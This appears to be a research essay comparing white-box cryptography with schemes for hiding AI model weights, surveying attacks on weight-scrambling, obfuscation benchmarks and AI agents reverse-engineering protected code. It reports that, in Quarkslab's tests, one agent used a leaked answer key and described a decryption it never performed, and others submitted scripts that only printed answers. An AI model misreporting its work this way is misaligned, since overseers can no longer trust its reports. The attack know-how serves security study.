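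*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these scrambling schemes and found that seven relied on permutations, scaling or both. The designers chose these operations to save time. If a scheme mixed all of a layer's neurons together, the TEE would need a full matrix multiplication to separate them again, which is the work the scheme was meant to offload. ReLU did not restrict the designers to these operations, because the TEE computes the nonlinear steps.

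The researchers attacked five of the seven with a method called ArrowMatch, which compares directions as in the two-neuron example and then briefly trains the result on less than 1% of the original training data. They used four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. On a measure where 0 means identical directions and 1 means unrelated ones, a fine-tuned neuron averaged 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest neuron. ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the neurons back in the right order in every test reported.

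The table gives the accuracy of an attacker's copy of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 kinds of picture:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| All the weights, unprotected | 92.8% |
| Scrambled weights, after ArrowMatch | 86.8% to 89.9% |
| Black-box access only | 44.1% |
| Scrambled weights, used as they are | 1.2% to 5.4% |

The test in the last row shows only that scrambled weights are a bad starting point for an attacker who doesn't try to unscramble them. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier papers commonly used it as evidence that scrambling worked.

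ArrowMatch needs a public model from which the private one was derived. Wang and colleagues accept that the older schemes may still protect a model trained from scratch. This exception is important because the most valuable commercial models generally aren't derived from public ones.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that the exception does not hold for one kind of design. Its main target was TransLinkGuard, a permutation scheme from 2024. At one point in each layer, the TEE takes a list of values a, adds random noise m, shuffles the sum and sends it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled weight matrix and returns a·W + m·W, and the TEE subtracts m·W. Calculating m·W takes as much work as calculating a·W, so a practical system prepares a few noise vectors and their products with W in advance, and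 makes new noise by mixing them in random proportions.

Noise made this way always lies in the small space that the prepared vectors span. With two prepared vectors in a three-dimensional space, for example, all the noise would lie on one plane. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an attacker who collects enough messages to the GPU can identify the noise space with linear algebra and then recover the permutation. Similar linear algebra defeats linear masking in white-box ciphers. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in about six minutes. At that rate, its 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They assumed that the TEE itself was flawless, and the attack needs no public ancestor of the model.

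Wang and colleagues had proposed a replacement for the schemes they broke. Their design, ArrowCloak, changes each neuron's weights wᵢ to

wᵢ′ = pᵢ·wᵢ + qᵢ·v

and then shuffles the neurons. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are secret, and v is a secret combination of the layer's own weight vectors that points every neuron in a new direction. The TEE can remove v cheaply because it is the same for the whole layer. In their tests, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than an attacker with black-box access, and the system ran 2.83 times as fast as one with the whole model inside the TEE.

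They also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the well-studied problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. They rewrote the attacker's task as an LWE problem and checked that the differences between the public and private weights looked like suitable errors. This shows only that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, but a proof of security has to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak is also much more regular than the LWE problems that cryptographers trust. Apart from the shuffling, three secret numbers per neuron determine the scrambling, so a layer with 768 neurons has 2,304 of them, whereas a random 768-by-768 matrix would have 589,824.

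In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak's publication, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented a break that exploits low-rank structure, which means that a matrix's rows can all be built from a few vectors. ArrowCloak's mask is a likely source of this structure, since it adds multiples of a single vector to every neuron.

Other researchers have attacked the older schemes and proposed replacements. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and proposed denser masks. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues judged existing schemes either insecure or slow and proposed another. In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* described the common scrambling operations in one algebraic form, attacked that form systematically and added two new operations meant to stop the attack. The oldest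 scrambling scheme in the *Game of Arrows* comparison dates from 2022, four years earlier. Michiels and colleagues did something similar for table-based ciphers in 2008, six years after the first designs.

### Hiding a model in compiled code

Some defences disguise the program around the weights instead. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for models inside phone apps, which anyone can unpack. It renames layers, conceals their parameters, disguises the network's structure and adds layers and connections, then builds a matching version of the software library that runs the model. In tests on ten models, it resisted existing tools that read model files or convert them to other formats, while adding about 20% to storage and almost nothing to running time.

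In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues studied models compiled into machine code. They first protected six models with four general-purpose obfuscators, but their attack still identified 98.5% of the operations, such as convolutions. Neural networks are unusually easy to analyse this way because they have almost no branches that depend on the input, so a single run on random data executes nearly all the code. Their arithmetic also mostly uses floating-point numbers, while many obfuscation methods work only on integers.

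The researchers then built NeuroShield, which merges operations, inserts fake ones and reorders calculations. The share of operations their attack could identify fell to 3.03% for three image models and to 47.18% for three models that process text or similar sequences. Protected programs took 7.8% to 36.1% longer to run.

In these figures, an operation counts as recovered if the attacker finds its type and the sizes of its inputs and outputs, so the figures do not measure how well NeuroShield hides the weights. In an ordinary compiled model, each operation reads its weights from a block of memory that the attacker can find by logging memory accesses. Hiding the layout still makes the attacker's job harder, but it protects much less when the model follows a well-known architecture. Both tools' results come from their own designers, who tested them against earlier attacks or extensions of those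 attacks. Both teams put their code online, but it is unclear whether any outsider has tried to break it.

In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) address code lifting instead. They encrypt some of a model's weights with a key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in one machine's chips, so that a copy on another machine gives poor answers. In their example, accuracy falls from 97% to 75%. They consider only attackers who study the stored files, and leave attackers who watch the program run to future work. They point out that the correct value of a weight has to be available whenever the program uses it.

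### AES inside a neural network

In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues did the reverse and implemented AES as a neural network. Such a component could let a model decrypt its inputs or check that a user is authorised. They assume an attacker with only black-box access. The key enters the network as extra inputs that this attacker cannot see or change. This is equivalent to building constants into the first layer, where a white-box attacker could read the key.

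A network accepts any real number as an input, however, while ordinary AES accepts only bits. The simplest way to compute the XOR of an input bit x and a key bit k with ReLU is

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

This is correct when x and k are 0 or 1. For other values of x, it gives the distance between x and k. An attacker who submits 0.01 and then −0.01 gets the same result both times if k is 0. If k is 1, the results are 0.99 and 1.01, and the difference usually reaches the network's output. Testing every bit of a 128-bit key this way takes 256 queries.

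Limiting inputs to between 0 and 1 blocks this version of the attack, but Shamir and colleagues describe another in a talk on the same work. In the network's version of the S-box, small changes to the input have no effect on the output if all eight output bits are 0, which happens only when the input byte is 52 in hexadecimal. The attacker varies a plaintext byte until small changes stop affecting the final output, then XORs that byte with 52 to get the key byte. In their tests, this recovered the full AES-128 key every time. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, also had a 100% success rate with 1,000 random keys for each of the three AES key sizes.

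Gerault and colleagues then designed a defence that pushes each input towards 0 or 1 and forces the output to zero if any input is too close to the middle. The defence adds little to the size of the network. They proved that an attacker who queries the protected network with real numbers can learn nothing more about the key than by querying it with bits.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that, because of rounding, the defence fails to turn into a 0 or 1. They used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, so greater precision did not help. Kim and Lee fixed this flaw by adding a step that keeps inputs between 0 and 1, but whether the whole construction is secure with rounded numbers remains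 open.

This network was not designed to hide its weights from someone who could read them, so the attacks are weak evidence about white-box protection of a model. They do show that a correct proof about a network on paper may not hold for the program that runs it. TransLinkGuard avoided this problem by converting its numbers to integers before adding noise, but the way it generated the noise undermined its security argument.

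### How far the pattern repeats

Research on scrambled weights outside a TEE has followed a similar course to white-box AES. Designers proposed encodings that cancel out and added little computation, and tested them only against weak attacks. Attackers then broke them by using the structure that the encodings had to preserve. The first major repair lasted about a year. TaylorMLP was broken in a paper about seven months after its conference presentation, while the published cipher designs lasted one to four years. These delays are too few to show that weights are easier to extract than keys.

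The sample is small in other ways too. The attacks with detailed results cover ArrowCloak, TaylorMLP and five permutation or scaling schemes. Those five are so alike that the seven schemes represent only about three separate ideas. Some researchers also worked on several of the papers. Ziqi Zhang, for example, co-wrote both *No Privacy Left Outside* and *Game of Arrows*. As with ciphers, teams that break a scheme often introduce their own in the same paper, and researchers rarely publish failed attacks. The ArrowMatch tests left out GroupCover, the one scheme in the comparison that mixes neurons together, because it is slow, so they provide no evidence that it resists the attack.

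The results are more informative about software that uses the same encodings without a TEE. In the split designs, the attacker recovered the weights without seeing the permutation, the scaling or the nonlinear steps. A customer who held the whole program would see those too, so moving the TEE's share of the work into ordinary software could only make the attack easier.

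## How well AI agents reverse-engineer protected programs

An attacker often needs more time to understand a white-box program than to extract its key, as the attack on the 2017 contest winner showed. Commercial products depend on reverse engineering staying slow. In the master's thesis *Learning white-box*, Friptu (2023) trained a machine-learning model to pick out the functions most likely to belong to a white-box cipher, so that an engineer has less code to read.

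AI agents can now do much more of the work of reverse-engineering a program. An agent is a language model that runs tools such as debuggers, reads the results and decides what to try next. If agents make reverse-engineering expertise easier to get, the survival times from past contests and products will overstate how long similar programs would last today. There seems to be no public report of an agent extracting a key from a true white-box program, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

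### Ciphers with carelessly stored keys

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on small programs that encrypt an input and compare the result with a stored value. The agent has to find the input that matches. The 432 programs combine 48 ciphers, three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the compiler leaves the code fairly close to what the programmer wrote. At the second, it rearranges the code for speed, which makes it harder to follow. The third level also disguises telltale constants, such as the AES S-box, until the program runs. A standard search tool recognised 20 of the 48 ciphers at each of the first two levels and only one at the third.

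None of these programs is a white-box implementation. They store the key whole, store it in pieces, or calculate it from a fixed seed with a weak random number generator. In all three cases the complete key is in memory at some point, and Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who finds the right place can copy it. Chen and colleagues also left out professional obfuscation tools. CREBench therefore tests whether agents can recognise and reconstruct a cipher from machine code, which is only the preparation for most white-box attacks.

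Agents earned 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the cipher, extracting the key, rewriting the program in Python and finding the input. They had three attempts at each program, and the best one counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 64 points out of 100, and GPT-5.2 averaged 59. GPT-5.4 found the input for 59% of the programs. It earned full marks on 41% of them, compared with 30% for GPT-5.2, 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four models each earned full marks on less than 6%.

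Average scores fell with each increase in difficulty. On 48 programs from the hardest level, GPT-5.4 averaged 47.6 points. A team of three human experts averaged 92.2 on the same programs, with one attempt and up to two hours for each. Running GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised its score to 62.7, closing about a third of the gap with the experts.

Agents often mistook an unfamiliar cipher for a famous one. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, wrongly answered "AES" 306 times. This habit would do little to protect a white-box AES program, because AES would be the right guess. Agents also rarely succeeded when they used the debugger heavily. They earned full marks in 13.7% of attempts that never used it, but in only 0.8% of those that used it eight times or more. Chen and colleagues think heavy debugging is usually a sign that an agent is already lost, not the cause of its failure.

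### Programs with commercial-style protection

The programs in CREBench average only 526 lines of code, and Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) dismiss them as toys in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Their own benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines, including games, file compressors and simulated malware. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing everything from scratch so that no model could have seen the code. The programs come in 262 versions, each with six tasks, such as decoding an archive or triggering a hidden behaviour in a game.

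Of these versions, 128 have an added layer of protection that borrows ideas from commercial obfuscators. It encrypts each small block of code under a separate key. In the stronger settings, it decrypts a block only when the program reaches it and later encrypts it again. A custom virtual machine runs the code that derives the keys. The program also checks for debuggers and mixes the result into the key, rather than stopping when it finds one. An attacker using a debugger therefore gets the wrong key and has no simple yes-or-no test to remove. In half of the settings, a licence server supplies part of the key material on each run.

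The table shows results for the five best models in the public test, which kept each company's safeguards on and limited agents to 500 steps and six hours per program:

| Model | Programs fully solved | Average score on protected programs (out of 6) | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
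| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0.33 | $7.22 | $66.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 0.11 | $11.02 | $138.54 |

The protection worked well against most models. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 points on comparable unprotected programs and close to zero on protected ones. GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.10 points lower on protected programs, although its costs rose by about half.

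The percentages in the second column exclude runs that produced no gradable result. GPT-6 Astra had 81 such runs, including every game, mostly because its safeguards refused the task. Games later proved to be its hardest category, so 82.3% probably overstates its ability. The refusals also show that safeguards can hinder an attacker, at least one who relies on the public version of the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have staff among the paper's authors, also tested models internally without safeguards or budget limits. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the 262 versions on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%. The 27,000 lines of protection code made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. Its single-attempt rate was 88.7% on unprotected programs (excluding firmware) and between 82.8% and 90.6% under the eight protection settings.

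GPT-6 Astra still failed in 126 of its 1,048 attempts at the highest effort setting, and Spence and colleagues point out that an agent would need a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone stealing a cipher key can usually do this by encrypting one block with the candidate key and comparing the result with the program's output, unless external encodings scramble that output.

Spence and colleagues say their protections can only make an attack harder. No local defence can stop an attacker who controls the machine from eventually seeing the code the processor must execute. Even a key supplied by a server must be in memory during an authorised run, where the attacker can read it.

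White-box cryptography is meant to avoid this weakness by never assembling the key in memory. The obfuscation around a white-box cipher therefore only has to slow down an attacker who is trying to reach and understand the tables. If agents handle commercial obfuscators as well as they handled this one, a vendor would have to rely mainly on the cipher design, and attackers have broken every published white-box design for a standard cipher.

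### Agents that go around the protection

Agents don't need to fully understand obfuscated code to reverse-engineer it. The 2026 Recon talk *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* argues that the main advance is their ability to coordinate existing tools.

In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, Quarkslab, a company that develops software protections, describes spending a couple of weeks asking agents to recover hidden text from increasingly well-protected programs. One program encrypted six pieces of text with AES, using keys derived from a single master key. The agents mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Opus 5 in later sessions, and took about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code.

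Agents found the routine that decoded the text, copied the relevant part into a script or ran it in an emulator, and read the output. The researchers never saw an agent remove a protection. The agents' method is similar to code lifting, and it works even if the key stays hidden.

The agents were also unreliable. One found an answer key that the researchers had left in its workspace, then described a decryption it had never carried out. Others delivered scripts that supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. Several agents concluded that they were looking at malware because the protective code checked for debuggers. Quarkslab suggests exploiting this unreliability by having a program return a plausible wrong answer when it detects an attack. That could work for hidden text, but an attacker could detect a wrong AES key with the one-block check.

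*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) reports that three agents from December 2025 solved between 58% and 79% of 24 competition puzzles. Taking away the decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into something like source code, barely changed the results. False clues worked better as a defence. One puzzle used a cipher called XTEA but included constants that suggested other ciphers, and four of the five agent set-ups failed to solve it. Another was so hard to debug that every agent failed, but no human competitor had solved it either. Two agents took 11 and 13 minutes to solve a puzzle that only 0.7% of competitors had solved.

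The closest published work to an agent running DCA may be a framework by Annamalai and Kulkarni (2026), in which a language model directs power analysis of a hardware AES circuit. For white-box software, DCA is already automatic, so an agent would help most with the preparation, by finding the cipher, getting the program to run under a tracing tool and clearing away obstacles.

### AI for defenders

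AI can also write protections. This could help vendors who rely on replacing a design before attackers understand it, because inventing new designs has taken the most effort.

The best evidence comes from a one-week project in April 2026, described in Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*. The researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small password-checking program protected in various ways by Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The model could study the code but not run it. It solved seven of the 19 protected versions that the researchers could evaluate, but none of the seven most heavily protected. Including one unprotected version, successes cost an average of $2.39 and failures $4.83.

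They then used the same model to write new protections, tested each one against it, read its reasoning to see what had given the secret away, and made improvements. Three designs eventually defeated it:

- The first wraps the program in 100,000 layers of encryption. The computer removes them in about 55 milliseconds, but the agent had to imitate the process in a slow script and ran into the $10 spending limit.
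- The second hides the password check inside a modified open-source library. Earlier versions failed, but the seventh held even when the researchers told the agent that something was hidden.
- The third scatters the check across 20 of 3,000 similar functions. The agent solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56. It failed on the second after 46 minutes and $8.83.

These results show that a small team can quickly produce varied protections, but not that the protections would last. An agent that could run the first program would get through all its layers almost at once. Elastic Security Labs expects the protections' advantage to be short-lived and thinks a skilled human would defeat such tricks within five minutes. All the tests used one model and one simple target, and none of the protections was a white-box cipher.

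Bear (2026), in *The Mythos Era*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up on a protected program after using 970 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as it had needed for the unprotected version. Bear is a product manager at Thales, which sells software protection. The agent was looking for vulnerabilities rather than a key.

Some defences aimed specifically at AI have failed. Spence and colleagues used notices in their programs to ask agents to stop. Capable agents immediately recognised that the notices did nothing, and in one case a notice helped reveal where the protected code was.

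An attacker can also keep a copy of a program and wait for a better model, while the vendor can test the program only against models that exist when it ships. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, fully solved 31.5% of its gradable programs in the public test, and its successor solved 82.3%. Replacing the program later doesn't protect a secret in the old copy, which matters if the secret is still valuable.

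### A well-funded attack on one target

Benchmarks measure average success across many programs on small budgets. GPT-6 Astra's public runs cost about $13.50 per program, and agents in CREBench could take only 30 steps per attempt. Someone trying to steal a valuable secret needs to succeed only once, and could spend far more, run many agents at once, and have experts direct them.

AI agents can achieve much more with a larger budget. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees and that the model worked largely on its own. Neither attack affects systems in use, and both targets were published algorithms, not keys hidden in software.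 But each attack cost more than 7,000 times the average cost of running GPT-6 Astra on an SRE-Bench program, so a failure on a benchmark budget is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Benchmark designers also try to remove shortcuts that a thief could use. An agent that looks for the easiest route to an answer would be well suited to finding mistakes like leaving a readable copy of the Widevine key on the Nexus 5.

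High benchmark scores are also limited evidence. Every program in SRE-Bench has a confirmed solution, but a commercial white-box product might need a new cryptographic attack that nobody has found. Many commercial programs are also much larger than 17,000 lines. The WhibOx contest entries would be a more direct test, but researchers have published solutions to several of them, and a model may have learned those solutions in training.

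## Where the comparison between keys and weights holds and where it fails

The record of white-box ciphers suggests that hidden weights will leak too. As an argument from precedent, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A customer who wants to extract a model's weights has the same access to the program as the attackers who extracted cipher keys.
2. Developers hide weights with the same kind of methods that designers used to hide keys.
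3. Those methods failed to protect the keys.
4. They will therefore probably fail to protect weights.

### Testing each step

The claim about access holds for any model that runs entirely in ordinary software. The customer can read, run, trace and change every part of it, and also sees plain inputs and outputs. A cipher designer can sometimes hide the plain inputs and outputs with external encodings, for example by having a film server scramble the data before sending it. But someone using a language model types readable text and expects a readable answer, so any scrambling has to happen on their own machine. Models are like cipher programs without external encodings here, which Chow and colleagues advised against. The customer has less access only if a TEE or a server runs part of the computation.

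Most published schemes for hiding weights rely on encodings that cancel out, as the white-box AES designs do. The encodings for weights are usually simpler, and if the more complicated AES encodings failed, there is little reason to expect the simpler ones to do better. The AES precedent would not apply to a scheme based on a different idea.

Whether the methods failed to protect keys depends on how long the keys had to stay secret. Attackers broke every published design for a standard cipher and all 265 contest entries, so the methods did not protect keys indefinitely. But some products needed only days or weeks of secrecy and may well have got it. The eleven broken schemes are also weaker evidence than eleven independent experiments would be, because most were variations on one idea and the same few people broke many of them.

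White-box cryptography's record predicts how well code can hide weights only if keys leaked for reasons that also apply to weights. One reason was that the encodings had to cancel, which let attackers compose several tables until only the outermost encodings remained. Encoded weights must also produce the right output, so this reason applies to them too. Another reason was that attackers already knew everything about AES except the 16-byte key. The comparison is weakest here, because this is only partly true of a neural network.

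### Why weights are harder to protect

An AES key with one wrong bit is useless, but a model can work almost as well as the original even if every weight is slightly wrong. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* therefore counts an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's.

An attack on hidden weights could leave sizeable errors and still produce a useful model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the retraining had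 not supplied the knowledge. The larger Qwen2-7B fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it had only a twentieth of the retraining. At 3 bits it scored 65.5%.

A thief may not need to extract the weights, because a copied model is useful on its own, whereas a copied decryption program is useful only as long as there are encrypted films to feed it. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the folder where a test version of Chrome stored the weights and explains how to run them with MediaPipe, a separate Google toolkit. The user wave-on-discord posted the 1.78-gigabyte file on the same site, in *gemini-nano*. The weights seem to have been in a standard format, so this case didn't test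 whether hiding works, but it shows how easy it is to copy a model when nothing ties it to one machine. If the weights were hidden in tables, a thief could still run the copy but would find it harder to fine-tune.

A vendor can replace a stolen key so that the old one unlocks nothing new, but a stolen model keeps working. Yang and colleagues point out that a developer cannot easily switch protection schemes after one is broken, because the copies already released remain at risk. Replacing a model also takes much more data than replacing a key. According to Chrome for Developers' *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, every update to the browser's model is a complete new download. Brown and colleagues propose marking weights with a hidden 128-bit label that records where and when a copy leaked, which could help a company trace a leak but not undo it. The label survived fine-tuning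 in their tests, although they did not try to remove it deliberately.

Masking the same weights repeatedly can help the attacker. Several schemes that use a TEE change their secret masks regularly. The attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* collects differently masked versions of one weight matrix. Because the underlying weights stay the same, four suitable versions are enough to remove the main mask with linear algebra. In 2002, Chow and colleagues had left open the similar question of what an attacker could learn from several programs with the same key.

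A model's answers also reveal something about its weights, whereas nobody knows a practical way to get an AES key from AES outputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the output of a ReLU network changes slope wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the first layer, the change in slope is proportional to that neuron's weights, so measuring it gives the weights up to a scale factor. In *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, Schneier called one such attack "much more theoretical than practical", and Wu and colleagues tested only networks with layers of 8 to 64 neurons. But these attackers have only black-box access. A white-box attacker can run one layer at a time, which turns a large model into many small extraction problems.

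A thief also has more to gain from a model than from a key. Yang and colleagues note that training a model often costs millions of dollars, so it could be worth spending $100,000 to extract one, though not to extract a single payment key.

### The cost of putting weights in tables

A developer could try to apply the 2002 AES method directly. Suppose that each weight takes 8 bits, as does each value it multiplies. The table for a weight w lists the product w·x for all 256 values of x, and each product takes two bytes:

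256 × 2 bytes = 512 bytes per weight

7 billion × 512 bytes ≈ 3.6 terabytes

The plain model takes up 7 gigabytes, so the tables are 512 times as large. They also need encodings, because the entry for x = 1 in an unencoded table is the weight w itself.

A neuron then has to add thousands of products. A processor cannot add encoded numbers directly, so the additions need tables too, as the XORs did in the AES design. Unlike XOR, addition carries from one digit to the next, so each table takes two 4-bit digits and a carry. That makes 2^9 = 512 entries, or 512 bytes at one byte each, and a 16-bit sum needs four such tables. Each weight needs roughly one addition, so if every table has its own encodings, the additions take another 2,048 bytes per weight, or over 14 terabytes for the model. This is an underestimate, because sums of thousands of products do not fit in 16 bits.

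Even these tables would leak information about the weights. The table for a weight of zero gives the same output for every input, whatever its encodings. If the output encodings work on 4 bits at a time, an attacker can also count the different values that the output's lowest 4-bit digit takes: 16 if the weight w is odd, 8 if w is divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so on. White-box AES needed mixing bijections to defeat a similar counting attack.

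White-box AES is about 177 times as large as an unprotected version and does roughly ten times as many operations. The model grows by a broadly similar factor in size, but AES starts at 4,352 bytes and stays under a megabyte, while the model goes from fitting on a laptop to needing a rack of disks. The protected model would also be very slow, because an ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights for each word or part of a word, which here means 7 billion lookups before any additions. Processors typically fetch memory in 64-byte blocks, so those lookups could move up to 448 gigabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for the plain model.

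A film player can limit this overhead by using the white-box cipher only to decrypt a short key. A model has no such small step to protect. Even if a developer encrypted the weights and hid the key in a white-box program, the computer would have to decrypt the weights before using them, and an attacker could then read them from memory.

This overhead pushes developers towards encodings that take little compute to apply and undo, which in practice means simple linear ones. Developers face the same pressure when a TEE holds the secrets. As *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* explains, preparing the masks and recovering the outputs must take much less computation than the multiplication itself. Adding a completely random matrix to a weight matrix W doesn't meet this requirement, because removing its effect takes as much work as multiplying by W.

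Developers have therefore chosen masks with a simple structure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that the scrambling in seven published schemes always has the form

W′ = (W + S + L)·D·Π

where S has few nonzero entries, L has low rank, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. A scheme may leave out some of these parts. Each part is cheap because it leaves most of W's structure alone. S changes few entries, L affects only a few directions, and D and Π never mix one column with another.

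Some parts of a language model allow more thorough linear encodings. Attention, the part that relates words to each other, compares them using two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Basic attention has no nonlinear step between the two, so the developer can scramble both with any invertible matrix O and the effects cancel. Brown and colleagues tested whether this would make fragments stolen at different times hard to combine. However, the product of the two matrices stays the same whatever O is, and an attacker can use it to line up the fragments. Brown and colleagues recovered useful weights for one layer with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder, but a customer with one complete copy would not need to, because the scrambled matrices already work together.

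### What might help the defender

A model has billions of weights to recover, while an AES-128 key has 16 bytes. This extra size protects the weights much less than it would if the attacker had to guess them all at once, because the known attacks work on one weight, neuron or layer at a time. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, or more slowly. In Yang and colleagues' attack on TaylorMLP, the largest model had 100 times as many hidden weights as the smallest, but the attack took 29 times as long.

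Only one 16-byte key is right, whereas any reordered or rescaled set of weights that computes the same function will do.

A better argument for the defender is that a private model has no public counterpart to AES's S-box. Attackers could check their guesses about AES against published tables and matrices, but nobody outside the company has seen the private model's matrices. This helps much less if the company fine-tuned a public model, because attackers can then check their guesses against the public model's weights. They can often identify the public model with standard fingerprinting methods.

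A model trained from scratch is safe from attacks like ArrowMatch, but not from those that broke TaylorMLP and TransLinkGuard. A scheme designed for such models has fewer attacks to resist, so it might last longer than the record of white-box ciphers suggests.

A model's size can also slow down theft. Brown and colleagues model a thief who has broken into a company's servers and hides the weights in the answers sent to 200,000 fake accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, their formula gives about 118 days to smuggle out a model with 1.8 trillion weights. Compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size reduces this to less than four days. Compression that extreme also lowers accuracy. Qwen2-1.5B lost about eight percentage points on MMLU at close to that level.

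A customer with the model installed already has the file. Over a 100-megabit connection, sending a plain 7-gigabyte model to a friend takes about nine minutes. Sending the 3.6 terabytes of tables would take about 80 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible, and anyone who removed the encodings would need to send only 7 gigabytes.

Size would be a stronger defence if a model were incompressible, meaning that no much smaller program could do the same job. Trained weights contain patterns that a thief can use to shrink them, as the compression results show, whereas the tables of a cipher such as SPACE have no known patterns of this kind. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights were less correlated, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Even perfect incompressibility would only prevent a thief from making a smaller copy. A customer who has the full-size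 file could still run it, study it or pass it on.

Some developers may be content to let customers read the weights as long as they cannot fine-tune them. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a model with 8 billion weights to test existing methods for removing hazardous knowledge or making that knowledge hard to restore. Eight of these methods each produced a version that initially scored between 20% and 33% on questions about dangerous biology. At the highest learning rate tested, every version rose above 60% after an average of 20 to 66 training steps.

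They then designed SpecDef, which greatly enlarges the strongest effects of selected weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the enlargement, so the model's answers stay the same. Training becomes much more sensitive to small changes in the weights and has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting. With enough enlargement, the steps become too small to have any effect. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

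SpecDef provably slows down ordinary fine-tuning. But Rosati and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of such methods, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in model size. They still see a use for SpecDef in preventing accidental misuse. White-box cryptography's record is of little help in judging that use, because white-box ciphers are meant to resist a determined attacker.

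### Three readings of the precedent

The most pessimistic view is that every practical way of hiding weights on a customer's machine will fail, because the encodings have to cancel out, they must stay simple to limit the extra computation, and a thief can settle for an approximate copy. But no theorem rules out a better method, and the experiments on weights cover only a few ideas. No named researcher appears to defend this view for weights in general. Several of the teams that broke weight schemes went on to propose new ones, so they presumably expect something to work. The closest support is a proof by Rosati and colleagues, but it concerns fine-tuning rather than secrecy.

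Hiding weights might still buy useful time. Chow and colleagues argued this about keys, saying that each successful attack on a film player would be "good for an interval", such as part of a film. A model loses commercial value as better ones appear, so a scheme that lasted a year might protect most of its sales. It would do less to contain dangerous abilities, which remain dangerous in an outdated model. The delay also helps the company only if the thief cannot reuse the attack on the next model.

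Nobody appears to have made the full case for this reading of weights either, but some researchers take similar positions on related problems. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses secret reordering and rescaling to defend against attackers who want to tamper with particular weights. It claims to make such tampering harder but does not claim to provide cryptographic secrecy.

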